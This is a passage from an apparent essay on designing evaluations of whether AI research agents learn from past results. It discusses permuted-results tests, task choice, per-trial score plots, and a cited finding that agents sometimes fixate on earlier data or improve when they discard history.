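Permuted results may hurt a capable agent more than a weak one. Suppose a shuffled history shows the best score next to a learning rate a hundred times too high. A weak agent may not notice, while a strong one may suspect a bug and use several trials to look for it. In Owkin's *Towards AI scientists that learn from the lab*, Sonnet 4.6 found 26 to 41 percent fewer hits on four of the ten features when it saw permuted results than when it saw none. The paper describes the agent as chasing "phantom signals". Such a drop proves that the agent reads its results, but comparing its performance with real results and with no results is a better measure of how much the results help.

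An agent that reasons well may also need very few trials. If it picked nearly the best settings on its first attempt, it would have little left to learn, and the arms with and without results would tie, as they do for Agent B. The value of results also depends on the task, even for a single model. Sonnet 4.6 found 26 more hits on one cell feature when it could see results, but fewer than 2 more on another. An evaluator should therefore include tasks that nobody could solve from general knowledge, and plot each arm's score after every trial. A lead that exists from the first trial reflects knowledge, while one that grows as results come in suggests learning.

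Paying more attention to past results isn't always better, either. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that agents stuck with options that earlier data had validated, and that only removing the history fully stopped this. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that research agents stop improving when they keep their whole history, even if several work together. Its alternative is a team that regularly discards everything except the best candidate and restarts from it. In a permuted-results test, such a team would seem to almost ignore its past results, since only one survives each restart. To avoid mistaking this for an inability to learn, an evaluator can add an arm in which the agent sees only the best candidate and its score.
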